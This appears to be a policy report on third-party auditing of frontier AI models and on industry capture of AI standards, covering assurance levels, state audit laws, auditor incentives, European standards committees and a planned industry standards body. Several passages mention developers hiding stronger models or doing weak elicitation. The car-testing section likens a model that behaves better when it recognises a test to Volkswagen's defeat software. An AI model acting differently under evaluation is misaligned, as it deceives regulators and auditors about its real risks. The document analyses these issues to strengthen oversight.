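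An auditor at AAL-1 can miss abilities that only sophisticated elicitation reveals, so if our developer tested its model carelessly, the auditor might repeat the mistake and confirm the result. An auditor at AAL-2 should catch a developer that ran the final test five times and reported the lowest score, but would not find a stronger model that the developer had hidden. AAL-2, the most a regulator could realistically demand in 2026, therefore depends on the developer not setting out to deceive its auditors.

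A higher level makes the evidence more trustworthy without making the test more relevant. If the 100 tasks leave out deceptive emails, an audit at AAL-4 could establish beyond reasonable doubt that the model scored 60, but the score still wouldn't measure how the model handles deceptive emails. The proposal calls for auditors to choose their own measures and check that tests measure the right thing, so a good auditor would object to the omission. However, a regulator can't tell from the level alone whether the auditor objected.

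Some contributors work for organisations that could carry out such audits, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, and would benefit if the idea were widely adopted. The proposal describes AAL-1 as the peak of current practice, so its claims about the higher levels are predictions, based partly on experience in other industries.

### What an auditor needs to see

According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, an auditor should at least be able to send a model large numbers of queries, which is enough to run the break-in tasks on the finished product. The auditor also needs the version of the model without safeguards and, for some questions, access to the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) or permission to train it further.

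To check the company itself, auditors need other evidence, such as incident reports, meeting minutes, records of release decisions and interviews with staff. To rule out a hidden model, they would need *compute accounting*, which means tracking the company's use of computing power closely enough to notice a large undisclosed use. This is technically hard, and at the lower levels auditors would have to take the company's word that it has no hidden model.

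Developers worry that auditors will leak their secrets or their models. Companies that plan to merge handle a similar problem with "clean teams", people who may see the other side's confidential files but take no part in decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict. AI auditors could likewise work on company premises or on monitored machines. The developer should also be unable to watch the tests, because it could use what it saw to train its next model to pass them. OpenMined, which builds privacy software, has worked with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute to try a system that protects both sides, but so far only on small models that were not in commercial use.

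A developer may still refuse access. Under the proposal, auditors should then assume the worst unless the company has a good reason, much as financial auditors qualify their opinion when they can't get evidence. A standard could make such refusals visible by requiring every audit report to list the kinds of access the auditor requested and received. It could also require the report to state which changes to the model would invalidate the result.

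At least one developer has asked for some of this to become law. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2026) quotes a framework from Anthropic under which each large developer would have to engage an independent evaluator. The evaluator would have access to the unredacted risk report, the most capable models and staff. It would publish its own review, which would also cover whether the company had redacted too much. It would largely control what the review said, provided it protected confidential information. That freedom matters because, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*, developers can now substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments.

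### Government testing agreements

Government institutes also test models before release. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the American institute, since renamed CAISI, access to major new models before and after their public release. CAISI signed new testing agreements with developers in May 2026. The UK AI Security Institute relies on similar voluntary arrangements.

These agreements give officials something that no document can, which is a chance to try an unreleased model themselves, and government testers may know things about real attackers that a private auditor doesn't. But neither institute has a legal power to demand a model. Developers usually grant this kind of access through individually negotiated contracts, and outsiders rarely see the terms. Unless a contract says otherwise, a developer that submits a model for testing has no duty to:

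- hand over the logs of its own tests;
- submit models that it uses only in-house;
- delay the release until the institute has finished;
- let the institute publish what it found.

A developer could also end the arrangement, which gives an institute some reason to stay on good terms with the developer. The European Commission doesn't have this problem because it can fine a provider that refuses access.

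The results may also not reach the officials who need them. CAISI is not a regulator, and the results of a test it runs for national security purposes don't automatically go to the California agency that receives reports under SB 53. A developer could have its model tested by CAISI and still send that agency a short summary that leaves out the result.

### The annual audit in Illinois

Illinois became the first American state to require outside audits of frontier developers when its governor signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, or SB 315, in July 2026, according to DLA Piper (2026). Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that the act resembles the laws of California and New York, except that it requires developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The duty applies from 1 January 2028 to frontier developers with annual revenue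 above $500 million. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) reports that only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation, about the price of one audit at AAL-2, and up to $3 million for later ones.

The auditor checks whether the developer complies with the act's section on safety frameworks and transparency reports. That section requires a developer to follow its own published framework, so the audit largely compares the developer's conduct with its own commitments. If our developer's framework says little about cyberattacks, the auditor will have little to check on that subject. The section also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so the audit might cover the developer's claim. But the act shares California's narrow definition of catastrophic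 risk, which seems to exclude cyberattacks that a person directs.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the Senate passed, requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In American accounting, "generally accepted auditing standards" are the rules for auditing financial statements. They cover how to plan an audit, gather enough evidence and document it, and an AI auditor could adapt much of this. But they don't cover how many attempts to allow in a hacking test. For that, the auditor would have to rely on "best practices", which could mean NIST's draft guidance, the Frontier Model Forum's report or the auditor's own habits.

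The same text gives the auditor access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and take no copies. The auditor's report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, describe any material deviations, assess the company's internal controls, and explain what information the auditor saw. The developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report.

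State officials who request the report also get the version redacted by the developer, so the auditor may know a good deal that the attorney general doesn't. The text exempts any unredacted version the state holds from public-records requests, so the drafters apparently expected officials to obtain some. Sending officials the full report would be simpler, since the public couldn't see it.

### California's registry and verification organisations

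California passed two laws on AI auditors in September 2026 but did not require anyone to hire one. MLex (2026) describes the laws as a first step towards audit requirements.

AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may sell or conduct audits of the internal controls that a company needs to comply with state law. The final text, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), requires auditors to follow "widely recognized industry standards" suited to the model, but only "to the extent appropriate standards are available". It doesn't name a substitute for cases where no appropriate standards are available. However, auditors must list their standards when they register and explain the basis for any claim that their methods are accurate or valid. The public could then at least see when two auditors use different standards.

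Each audit report must describe what the auditor did not assess and any material gaps in the auditor's access. The report goes to the company, and the law doesn't require anyone to send it to the state. Auditors must keep their evidence for ten years. Officials can investigate complaints about an auditor and remove the auditor from the registry. Licensed accountants who follow their profession's standards are exempt from the detailed rules on reports and independence.

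The rules on independence became weaker in one respect as the bill progressed. An earlier version banned auditors from taking a job with the audited company within 12 months of finishing the audit. The final version only bans individuals from seeking or accepting such a job while they are working on the audit, so they can apply the day after it ends. The law still requires people who had a significant role at the company in the matters under audit to wait 12 months before auditing it.

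Under SB 813, a state agency must publish criteria by 1 January 2028 for choosing auditors called independent verification organisations. The criteria must cover their technical expertise and independence. Applicants propose their own benchmarks, metrics and methods, according to the final text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). An organisation may charge the company it assesses market rates, provided the fee doesn't depend on the result.

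Earlier versions of the bill went much further. Early drafts, included in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), gave the developer of a certified model a defence against lawsuits, which a later draft reduced to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, by July 2026 the bill would have set up a state commission to write two kinds of audit standard, one setting the minimum for complying with state law and the other identifying systems that did substantially better. Legislators removed the commission and both standards on 24 August, so California will choose its leading auditors without specifying the standards they should use.

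The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, welcomed the cuts but still opposed the bill. It objected that the state's designation would make auditors look credible even though applicants need no accreditation, track record or independent validation of their methods. It also objected that the bill makes an audit under an "identified" standard relevant in a lawsuit without specifying who identifies the standard or how. Both criticisms are sound, although the alliance's members would benefit from its preferred alternative, which is for companies to assess their own impacts. In the meantime, a careful auditor in either state would probably test the developer against the developer's own framework and borrow test methods from NIST, and a regulator should ask which edition the auditor used.

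### The Gujarat experiment

Illinois and California both let the company choose and pay its auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested how this arrangement affects audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where certain industrial plants had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their pollution and report it to the regulator.

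The two-year experiment covered 473 plants. In a randomly chosen half, the rules changed in several ways at once:

- the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random;
- auditors received a fixed fee from a common pool instead of payment from the plant;
- independent technical staff measured the pollution again at a random sample of plants;
- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

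The other plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors. Those auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the researchers took their own measurements and found that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and plants cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The largest cuts came from the worst polluters, which were most likely to be penalized by the regulator.

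Some auditors worked under both sets of rules in the same period, and they reported more honestly under the new ones. These auditors were able to measure pollution correctly, so the main problem was their incentives. The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because the treated plants got nearly all of them together.

### Few buyers and few auditors

Illinois and SB 813 both ban payment that depends on the audit's result, but the Gujarat results suggest that such a ban isn't enough. Plants there didn't need to tie payment to the result, because auditors knew that an unwelcome report could lose them the client. That pressure is probably stronger in frontier AI. An auditor in Gujarat that lost a plant could look for another, but only a handful of developers are large enough to fall under the Illinois law, and losing one might cost an auditor a third of its income. An evaluator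 that also does research may depend on the same companies for early access to models.

Random assignment would be difficult to copy because it needs a pool of interchangeable auditors. If three organisations are qualified to audit our developer, but one has advised it on safety and another employs its former staff, only one can be assigned. People in this field also change employers often. By the time Singer, Ziosi and colleagues published their report on SB 53, one of its writers had joined Anthropic, another had joined the California agency that receives incident reports, and a member of the advisory group had gone to OpenAI. These moves are not improper, but a strict cooling-off rule would exclude many of the people who know enough to do an audit. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues conclude that California needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models.

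The common pool is easier to adopt. Illinois could charge each large developer a fee and pay auditors a fixed rate. The money would still come from the industry, but no company could stop paying an auditor who criticised it. *Frontier AI Auditing* requires payment from someone other than the company only at AAL-3 and above, though it calls for alternatives to be explored urgently for the lower levels. It also proposes a body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the one that supervises auditors of listed companies in the United States. That body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have the final say on its standards. The authority that three leading developers are reported to be planning might also set rules for auditors, but those companies would then be audited under the rules of a body they had helped to create.

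Re-checking an audit costs more in AI than in Gujarat, where a technician could measure a chimney again. A second full audit at AAL-2 might cost another million dollars. Checking a sample of the results would cost much less. Suppose our developer's auditor had changed 30 of the 60 successes to failures. A second team that compared the logs with the reported results for 10 of the 100 tasks, chosen at random, would have about a 98% chance of finding at least one change. This works only if the logs are genuine, and it wouldn't reveal that a test was too easy or that the auditor had put little effort into elicitation. To find those problems, the second team would need access to the model, and government institutes such as CAISSI may be best placed to do this.

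Gujarat also had a legal limit on particulates, so the regulator could tell from honest readings which plants were breaking the law. In Illinois, an honest auditor could report that a model had broken into 60 of 100 test networks, but the attorney general would have no legal limit to compare that result with.

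## How regulated firms can gain control of a standard

Illinois could ask a standards body to set that limit. The developers would then have good reason to send people to the committee writing the standard, and the committee should welcome them because nobody else knows as much about their models. The committee would need to learn from them without letting them decide how strict the standard should be.

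### Telling capture from expertise

*Regulatory capture* occurs when a rule or rule-making body is steered towards the interests of the firms it is meant to constrain. Taking part in a committee is not in itself capture. An engineer from our developer who explains that a hacking test needs sealed machines is sharing expertise, and her employer's critics would probably agree with her. If she then proposes that the official score should count only one try per task, she may have a point, since an intruder who sets off an alarm rarely gets a second chance. But her proposal would also lower the score her employer reports to 60, from the 78 its model reached within 20 tries.

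One test of such a proposal is whether the standard would be different if the people who bear the risk had as much knowledge and as many staff as the companies. A hospital's security team with the engineer's knowledge would want sealed machines too. It would probably also want the score for 20 tries, because an attacker who fails at one hospital can try 19 others. A standard that requires only the one-try score therefore looks captured, even if the engineer sincerely believed in it.

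Nobody can answer this question with certainty, because no committee has ever had that balance. It is still more useful than asking about motives, because a regulator can ask it about each clause of a draft. It also allows for clauses that benefit the industry and are still right.

George Stigler gave the classic explanation of regulatory capture in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). A few firms can each gain a lot from a favourable rule, while the cost to everyone else is spread so thinly that hardly anyone finds the rule worth fighting. Stigler therefore expected industries to acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit.

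Firms can gain control by giving a regulator too little information or too much. Wendy Wagner (2010) described the second method in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*. American agencies have to consider comments on a proposed rule, and the law does little to limit how long or complex those comments are. Companies can therefore send so much technical material that officials struggle to process it and public-interest groups give up.

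Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli studied private rule-making in *The New Global Rulers* (2011), partly through surveys of American and European firms. They concluded that market power alone does not determine which firms prevail in bodies such as ISO and the IEC. Firms do better when they hear about a proposal early and when their national standards system can present a single position.

### Staffing the committees

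Firms can most directly gain control of a standard by sending more people than anyone else to the committee that writes it. In *Bias baked in* (2025), Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, tried to count the members of JTC 21, the European AI standards committee. CEN and CENELEC publish no list of members, so the Observatory searched LinkedIn for people who said they took part, and added some whom other people's posts or conference profiles described as members.

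Of the 143 people it found, 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies, which together make 55%. Another 23 (16%) came from universities and think tanks, and 13 (9%) from civil society. Microsoft, IBM and Huawei each had four current employees on the list.

The Observatory could not confirm every membership. It saw no reason to expect bias in who reports being a member, which seems optimistic because consultants sell their standards experience and so have more reason than civil servants to advertise it. The size of the committee is also uncertain. The Commission told the Observatory that more than 200 experts were involved, but Hennessy and Mügge cite a figure of over 1,000 in *European standardization in flux*. The sample could therefore be about 70% of the committee or less than 15%.

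The European Commission reported a different balance in its February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman. It cited a questionnaire, begun by JTC 21's inclusiveness group in March 2025, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. The Commission gave no response rate and did not define "independents". If many consultants described themselves as independents, the two counts may not conflict. The Observatory's corporate share would fall from 55% to 38% if its 24 consultants were not counted as corporate.

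Neither count shows who influenced the text. An officer on one national committee told the Observatory that about 20 people there keep track of the work and at most five write standards. Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees also thought that the hours people spent on the work mattered more than the number of seats they held. One said that large technology companies pay people to spend 80 hours a week on standards, while civil society experts struggle to find five.

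Companies also disagree with each other. More than half of the corporate members the Observatory found worked for European firms. A medical device maker that builds on someone else's model may want the developer to disclose more. Small businesses have some power on the committee because their representative body, SBS, leads the working group responsible for risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. To prove capture, a researcher would have to trace a weakened clause through successive drafts to the person who proposed the change, which isn't possible because the drafts are confidential.

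Staffing affects a regulator's information mainly through the first draft of a standard. Kris Shrishak, a civil liberties researcher and long-time participant, told the Observatory that drafting often starts with an empty page and a call for contributions, so whoever already has an internal policy can shape the draft around it. If our developer's policy is to log successful test runs and discard the failures, a standard based on that policy would require only the successes to be reported. The regulator would receive a complete form and never learn about the failed runs.

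The usual remedy is to pay for other people to attend. The EU gives a total of about €4.2 million a year to the four organisations that represent consumers, workers, the environment and small businesses, for their standards work on all subjects. The Commission says this offsets most of their costs, while the Observatory considers the funding often insufficient. Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees wanted small, ongoing grants for academics and participants from the Global South.

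An outside group that joins a standards committee can contribute to its work. WITNESS, a human rights organisation, reports in *The quiet rooms where the rules of AI are being written* (2026) that it joined through the British standards body in March 2026 and has since proposed definitions and evaluation methods for watermarking. It also reports that civil society is "barely there".

Funding gives consumer representatives more time for committee work but does less to make up for their lack of knowledge. A funded representative still cannot test an unreleased model to check an engineer's claim about it. A committee working on hacking tests would probably gain more from borrowing a few testers from the UK AI Security Institute, who have seen such models, than from adding several more generalists.

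### The same company in several delegations

National standards bodies vote in JTC 21, and a multinational can join the body in each country where it has an office. One expert told the Corporate Europe Observatory about hearing people from seven countries voice very similar opinions, then realising that "they all have the same line manager". Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees described the same practice in the international committees. Both accounts come from anonymous sources, but the researchers gathered them separately.

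Civil society is even less represented in the few national bodies that publish their membership than in the Observatory's count of JTC 21. People from civil society made up two of 89 members in Britain and 4% in France. The Observatory also reports that Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations. A head of delegation must present the position the national committee has agreed, which limits what their employer can gain, but an influential person can help form that position.

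A regulator loses information here because it can't tell how many independent opinions a vote reflects. Agreement among seven countries suggests that seven groups examined the text, but if one company wrote the comments for all of them, the regulator has only that company's opinion.

Disclosing affiliations would fix much of this with little effort. The committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. The code of conduct forbids participants to reveal each other's identity or employer without consent, and consultants don't have to declare their clients publicly.

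The Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who opened an inquiry in September 2025. It asked the Commission to apply rules like those for its own expert groups, which would make affiliations, consultants' clients and minutes public. The Commission answered that it held no documents showing the experts' affiliations. It also argued that drafts and minutes aren't part of EU law, so the court ruling on free access to finished standards doesn't cover them. It added that expert-group rules would exclude AI companies altogether, because members must declare that they have no conflict of interest.

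That is a good argument against banning people with conflicts of interest, but not against naming their employers. In *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (April 2026), the European Ombudsman wrote that important issues remained and that the court had taken no position on minutes or lists of participants. She wanted to know whether the Commission had legal means to make the standards bodies more open. The inquiry led her to ask the Commission in November to increase transparency around the AI standards, though her requests are not binding.

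A change in the law could achieve more. On 6 October 2026 the European Commission proposed a new regulation on standards, according to Legal 500's *Commercially Connected Shorts* (2026). The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* reports that it would strengthen standards bodies' duty to include small firms, civil society, academics and public authorities, and add transparency requirements. The European Parliament and the Council still have to examine it.

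### Choosing the forum

A company that expects a strict text from one committee can try to get the work done in another. The Observatory's interviewees said that large technology companies have even more influence in SC 42, the international committee, than in JTC 21. The four European interest organisations have no automatic right to attend SC 42, and attending both committees would double their work. An expert active in both said that lobbying often kept the international texts to recommendations, because requirements cost the industry a lot of money.

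The clearest dispute concerned ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard on AI management. According to the same expert, American companies pushed for Europe to use it as the quality-management standard for the AI Act. The Microsoft employee who had edited ISO/IEC 42001 also edited the European project. The dispute delayed the start of the European work by more than a year.

The definition of risk shows why this mattered. ISO/IEC 42001 treats risk as risk to the organisation, while the AI Act covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Under the international definition, our developer could have filed an assessment of how a cyberattack with its model would affect its sales and reputation, and the authority would have learned little about the danger to a hospital.

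Companies have legitimate reasons to prefer international standards. One standard is cheaper to follow than several, and it lets regulators in different countries compare results. In this case, the Commission stopped the plan by ruling ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable.

Review by the European Commission is a real safeguard. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the draft standards for the AI Act and found problems, including with the level of detail in the technical requirements. Their checklist covers whether the tests are reproducible and whether the wording leaves room for arbitrary choices. The Commission has hired outside consultants for such checks in the past, including from Ernst & Young, which also has people on JTC 21, the committee drafting the AI standards, but it is using its own staff to review these standards.

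Hennessy and Mügge list other ways for the Commission to steer standards bodies, such as funding them, persuading them and withdrawing their authority. They conclude, partly from ten off-the-record interviews, that the Commission has more control than people usually assume, but that using it could damage the legitimacy of European standards. The Commission can also choose which bodies write a standard. It gave the AI work to CEN and CENELEC and left out ETSI, the European telecoms standards body, reportedly because American and Chinese companies had become dominant there.

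The Commission can reject a finished standard but can't rewrite it, and rejecting one shortly before a legal deadline leaves companies with no standard. It also reviews only the standards it has requested, so it would not review a test method for frontier models that a group of developers wrote on their own initiative.

### The developers who stayed away

The finding that OpenAI and several other advanced AI companies were largely absent from the formal bodies suggests that frontier developers had not captured SC 42 or JTC 21. Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees attributed the influence to certain established technology companies.

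According to Roberts and Ziosi, the absent companies work through faster institutions instead. Those institutions can be easier for a company to influence. Most participants in the Frontier Model Forum work for the developers, and the standards authority that three of the developers are reported to be planning could have the same problem.

Developers can also influence the law itself. Kevin Wei and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy about regulatory capture. The experts worried most about weak regulation, no regulation, or regulation that favours some goals too much over others. Agenda-setting came up as a channel of influence in 15 interviews, advocacy in 13, influence over academics in ten and the management of information in nine. These counts don't measure how often companies succeeded through each channel. The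 study covers policy in general, so it is only indirect evidence about standards committees.

### Process rules, easy metrics and vague wording

A company can also weaken a standard by influencing a few words in it, for example by arguing for rules about process instead of limits on results. Sebastian Hallensleben, then chair of JTC 21, told the Observatory that standards bodies tend to focus on process, which makes outcomes harder to enforce, and that many participants prefer best practice to enforceable requirements. Under a process rule, the regulator learns that our developer held a meeting about cyber risk, but not that its model broke into 60 test networks.

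Firms' preference for a standard without a threshold is not always self-interested. Nobody knows which score on a hacking test should count as too dangerous, and a committee that invented a number would mislead people. A well-staffed hospital might accept a first edition without a threshold, but it would be much less likely to accept one that didn't require the developer to report the score.

Easy metrics are harder to spot because the regulator still gets a number. Suppose our developer's model solves only 20 of 100 tasks on a benchmark of flaws planted in short programs. If its engineers persuade the committee to adopt that benchmark instead of the network tasks, every later report will be accurate, but the model will look harmless. They could defend the choice by pointing out that the short tasks are cheaper and easier to grade.

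Drafting test methods in public is the best remedy for this, provided it starts early. ETUC explains that anyone from a member country can comment at the public enquiry, even without belonging to the national standards body. But by then the committee has chosen the metric, and the draft doesn't show which ones it rejected. A committee could instead publish the candidate tests at the start, with existing models' scores on each and its reasons for preferring one. Outsiders could then see whether the committee had chosen the test on which its members' own models looked safest. The committee could still keep the tasks themselves secret, so that they don't end up in training data.

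In open drafting, companies can send far more comments than anyone else, a weakness that Wagner's work predicts. The drafters could limit the length of comments and require each one to name the clause it would change.

Vague wording gives firms control with even less effort. If a standard calls for "an appropriate number of attempts", one developer can allow one attempt and another can allow 20, and both comply. The regulator can't compare their scores or object to either choice. Some vagueness comes from honest compromise, because a committee that needs consensus may only be able to agree on a word that each side reads differently.

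### Delay, and who defines compliance in the meantime

Some of the Observatory's interviewees suspected that large companies slowed JTC 21 on purpose, to keep the work at the international level. Nobody has produced proof, and the committee had many ordinary reasons to be late. But a delay can shift control to companies whether or not anyone planned it, as the legal scholar Ignacio Cofone argued in *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* (Just Security, 2026).

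Some laws set general requirements, such as accuracy or human oversight, and leave the details to standards that don't yet exist. A company that has to comply must decide for itself what counts as adequate, and it writes that decision down. When something goes wrong, courts and regulators look at the company's documents because they have little else to compare its conduct with. The company's own choices can then determine what the law requires in practice.

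Cofone's examples come from outside frontier AI. The Dutch tax authority used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits and wrongly accused about 26,000 families. No published standard set an acceptable error rate, so nothing outside the agency forced a correction. In the United States, federal guidelines from 1978 explain how to check a hiring test for discrimination, but they were written with paper-and-pencil tests in mind. Employers who use AI to hire have to work out for themselves what the guidelines don't cover.

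He attributes the problem partly to underfunded standards bodies and partly to companies that prefer loose specifications. He also blames the gap between engineers, who think about how a system fails, and lawyers, who think about who is responsible. Few people can write a rule that works for both. He therefore wants engineers and lawyers to draft rules together from the start, and research funders to support frameworks that both can use. He would test any standard by asking whether a regulator can use it to judge a company against something other than the company's own choices.

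The argument is persuasive but slightly dated, because Cofone wrote before EN 18286, the first standard for the AI Act, took legal effect. That standard covers only quality management, so companies still have to define adequate accuracy and robustness themselves. He also acknowledges that this is risky for them, because a court or regulator may later reject their definitions.

His point applies more strongly to frontier models, for which the Commission has not even requested standards. If our developer gives its model one try per task when testing for hacking, and its competitors copy the method, a court that later has to decide what counted as careful testing in 2026 may find that every developer allowed only one try.

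The October 2026 proposal would clarify when the Commission may use common specifications, which are its fallback if a standard isn't ready. It would also allow wider use of specifications from other organisations under defined conditions. That could shorten the delay, but if those organisations consist mainly of developers, it would also make it easier for developers to choose a forum that suits them.

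### Costs that small rivals cannot bear

A large company may even support a demanding standard if smaller rivals can't afford to follow it. In *Making digital regulation work*, Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025) describe the European AI standards as a barrier to market entry, particularly for start-ups, because of the annual cost of compliance. They also report unequal influence in the committees that write the standards. Kilian runs an AI testing company, and Jäck works for an institute with ties to a venture capital firm, so both have a commercial interest in the subject.

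With fewer companies in the market, a regulator has fewer results to compare and depends more on each remaining developer. This matters more for hiring tools than for frontier models, since a company that can spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model can pay for a test. Cost is also a convenient argument for companies that want a weaker standard. A regulator could ask what evidence each expensive requirement would produce. Repeating a hacking test 20 times costs money but produces evidence, while a second layer of signatures on the same report probably doesn't.

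### How European car tests lost touch with the road

Nobody has measured how far company influence has distorted an AI standard. For cars, researchers could compare official test results with performance on the road.

Until 2017, European carmakers measured fuel consumption and carbon dioxide with the New European Driving Cycle, a gentle 20-minute run on rollers at an average of about 34 km/h. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, compared the official figures with fuel records from more than a million cars. The 2018 edition of its *From Laboratory to Road* estimated that new cars' real emissions were about 8% above the official figure in 2001 and 39% above it in 2017.

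The official average for new cars in the EU fell 30% between 2001 and 2017, from about 170 to 119 grams per kilometre. Adding back the gap between laboratory and on-road emissions gives a fall of only 10%, from about 184 to 165 grams. These adjusted figures are approximate because the drivers in the sample weren't randomly selected, but about two-thirds of the official improvement seems to have appeared only in laboratory tests.

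The gap between cars' fuel use in the test and on the road grew largely because carmakers became better at the test once taxes and, from 2009, binding EU targets depended on the result. An unrealistic test could explain a constant gap, but not its growth. Carmakers could choose favourable tyres, test at the warm end of the permitted temperature range and declare a figure up to 4% below the measured one. Some technologies, such as systems that switch the engine off when the car stops, also saved more fuel in the test than on the road.

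Volkswagen went further by installing software in its diesel cars that recognised the official test and reduced nitrogen oxide emissions only during it. About 11 million cars had the software, and some emitted up to 40 times the American limit on the road. These problems differ, and each has a counterpart in AI testing.

| Problem | Car testing | A hacking test | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
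| Weak test design | The driving cycle is too gentle | The tasks leave out deceptive emails | A better test |
| Gaming within the rules | The carmaker tests at the warmest permitted temperature | The developer does little elicitation because the standard sets no minimum | Fewer free choices, and repeat tests by outsiders |
| Fraud | Software cheats the test | The developer submits a weaker model and says customers get the same one | Checks on the product in use, and penalties |

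A model that behaves better when it recognises a test causes much the same error in test results as Volkswagen's software did, although its developer may not have intended it. A regulator should therefore check for this error without assuming fraud.

Much of the driving cycle predates the climate targets, so it was not originally a product of capture. Industry influence more plausibly explains why its weaknesses lasted so long. A European Parliament inquiry found in 2017 that the Commission and national authorities had known since at least 2004–05 that diesel cars emitted more nitrogen oxides on the road than in the test. In October 2015, weeks after the Volkswagen scandal broke, EU governments agreed that new diesel models could at first emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit in road tests, more than the Commission had proposed. Part of that margin allowed for the inaccuracy of portable equipment.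 But if people living beside busy roads had had as many engineers as the carmakers, they would probably have bargained for a smaller margin.

In 2017 the EU introduced a more realistic laboratory test and road tests for nitrogen oxides. New cars also began to record their own fuel use. In its first report on those data, in 2024, the Commission found that petrol cars registered in 2021 used 23.7% more fuel than their official figure and diesel cars 18.1% more. Plug-in hybrids emitted about 3.5 times as much carbon dioxide as their official figure. The gap for ordinary cars had narrowed, but the comparison with 2017 is rough because the test and the data were new.

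The Volkswagen fraud was discovered after researchers at West Virginia University measured cars' emissions on public roads. Better representation on the committees would not have revealed the cheating software, though it might have produced a stricter test. An AI standard could make a similar check possible by requiring developers to record confirmed misuse in a form that a regulator can compare with their test results. If our developer's model scored 5% on the official test but was repeatedly used in successful break-ins, the regulator would have reason to doubt the test, regardless of who wrote it.

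## The planned industry-run standards authority for frontier AI

According to press reports, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), to set standards for testing frontier models, reporting incidents and qualifying auditors. The companies would thus help run the organisation that chooses the tests, although they would gain the most from easy ones. They also know more than almost anyone about how to design rigorous tests.

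### How the plan lost its government oversight

Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a different version in July 2026. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he suggested that the United States set up a standards body under federal oversight, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organisation that polices American stockbrokers. He wanted the new body's board to include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. Developers would at first share new models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). If the body found major risks, it could coordinate a slowdown in development, according to Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026).

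The chief executives of OpenAI and Microsoft praised the idea, but the federal part soon met opposition. According to 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, the White House's draft executive order for a public-private regulator stalled after the heads of Meta and Nvidia publicly opposed it. Officials then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to reach agreement within the industry before the government became more involved.

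The three companies went ahead without the government. OpenAI itself said on 15 September that it was working on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Most of the details, however, come from anonymous sources in The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, published on 24 September, which said the companies hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027.

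By early December, one news aggregator had reported that the authority had opened, but better sources had not confirmed it. On 2 December, *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) still described a FINRA for AI as one of several ideas under discussion.

### What SAFA would do, and what nobody has settled

Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog* gives the fullest account in English of SAFA's planned functions. 李 adds that SAFA would set the criteria for which models need evaluation.

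| Reported function | How it could help a regulator | What the reports leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Support outside organisations that test models before release | Scores from different developers would be easier to compare | Whether SAFA would also run tests |
| Write guidelines for reporting safety and security incidents | Companies would share one definition of an incident | Whether the reports go to any government |
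| Define what companies' voluntary commitments mean in practice | Auditors would have something definite to check | What happens to a company that breaks one |
| Set qualifications for auditors | Officials could recognise a competent auditor | Who would check SAFA's choices |
| Decide which models need evaluation | Developers would have less room to argue that a model isn't "frontier" | Whether non-members would have to comply |

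The working group disagrees about who should run the tests. Some members think that CAISI, the government's testing centre, lacks the resources to test frontier models thoroughly, and want SAFA to do additional evaluations. The choice matters to a regulator partly because it determines who holds the records. If SAFA rather than CAISI tests our developer's model, which broke into 60 of 100 test networks on one try and 78 within 20 tries, a private body has the logs instead of a federal agency, and no report describes a duty to pass them on.

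Membership is also undecided. 李 reports that Meta and many developers of open models are not expected to be in the first round of evaluations, though SAFA's standards might apply to them later if their models became capable enough. Some people in the industry worry that these developers would have trouble helping to write the standards.

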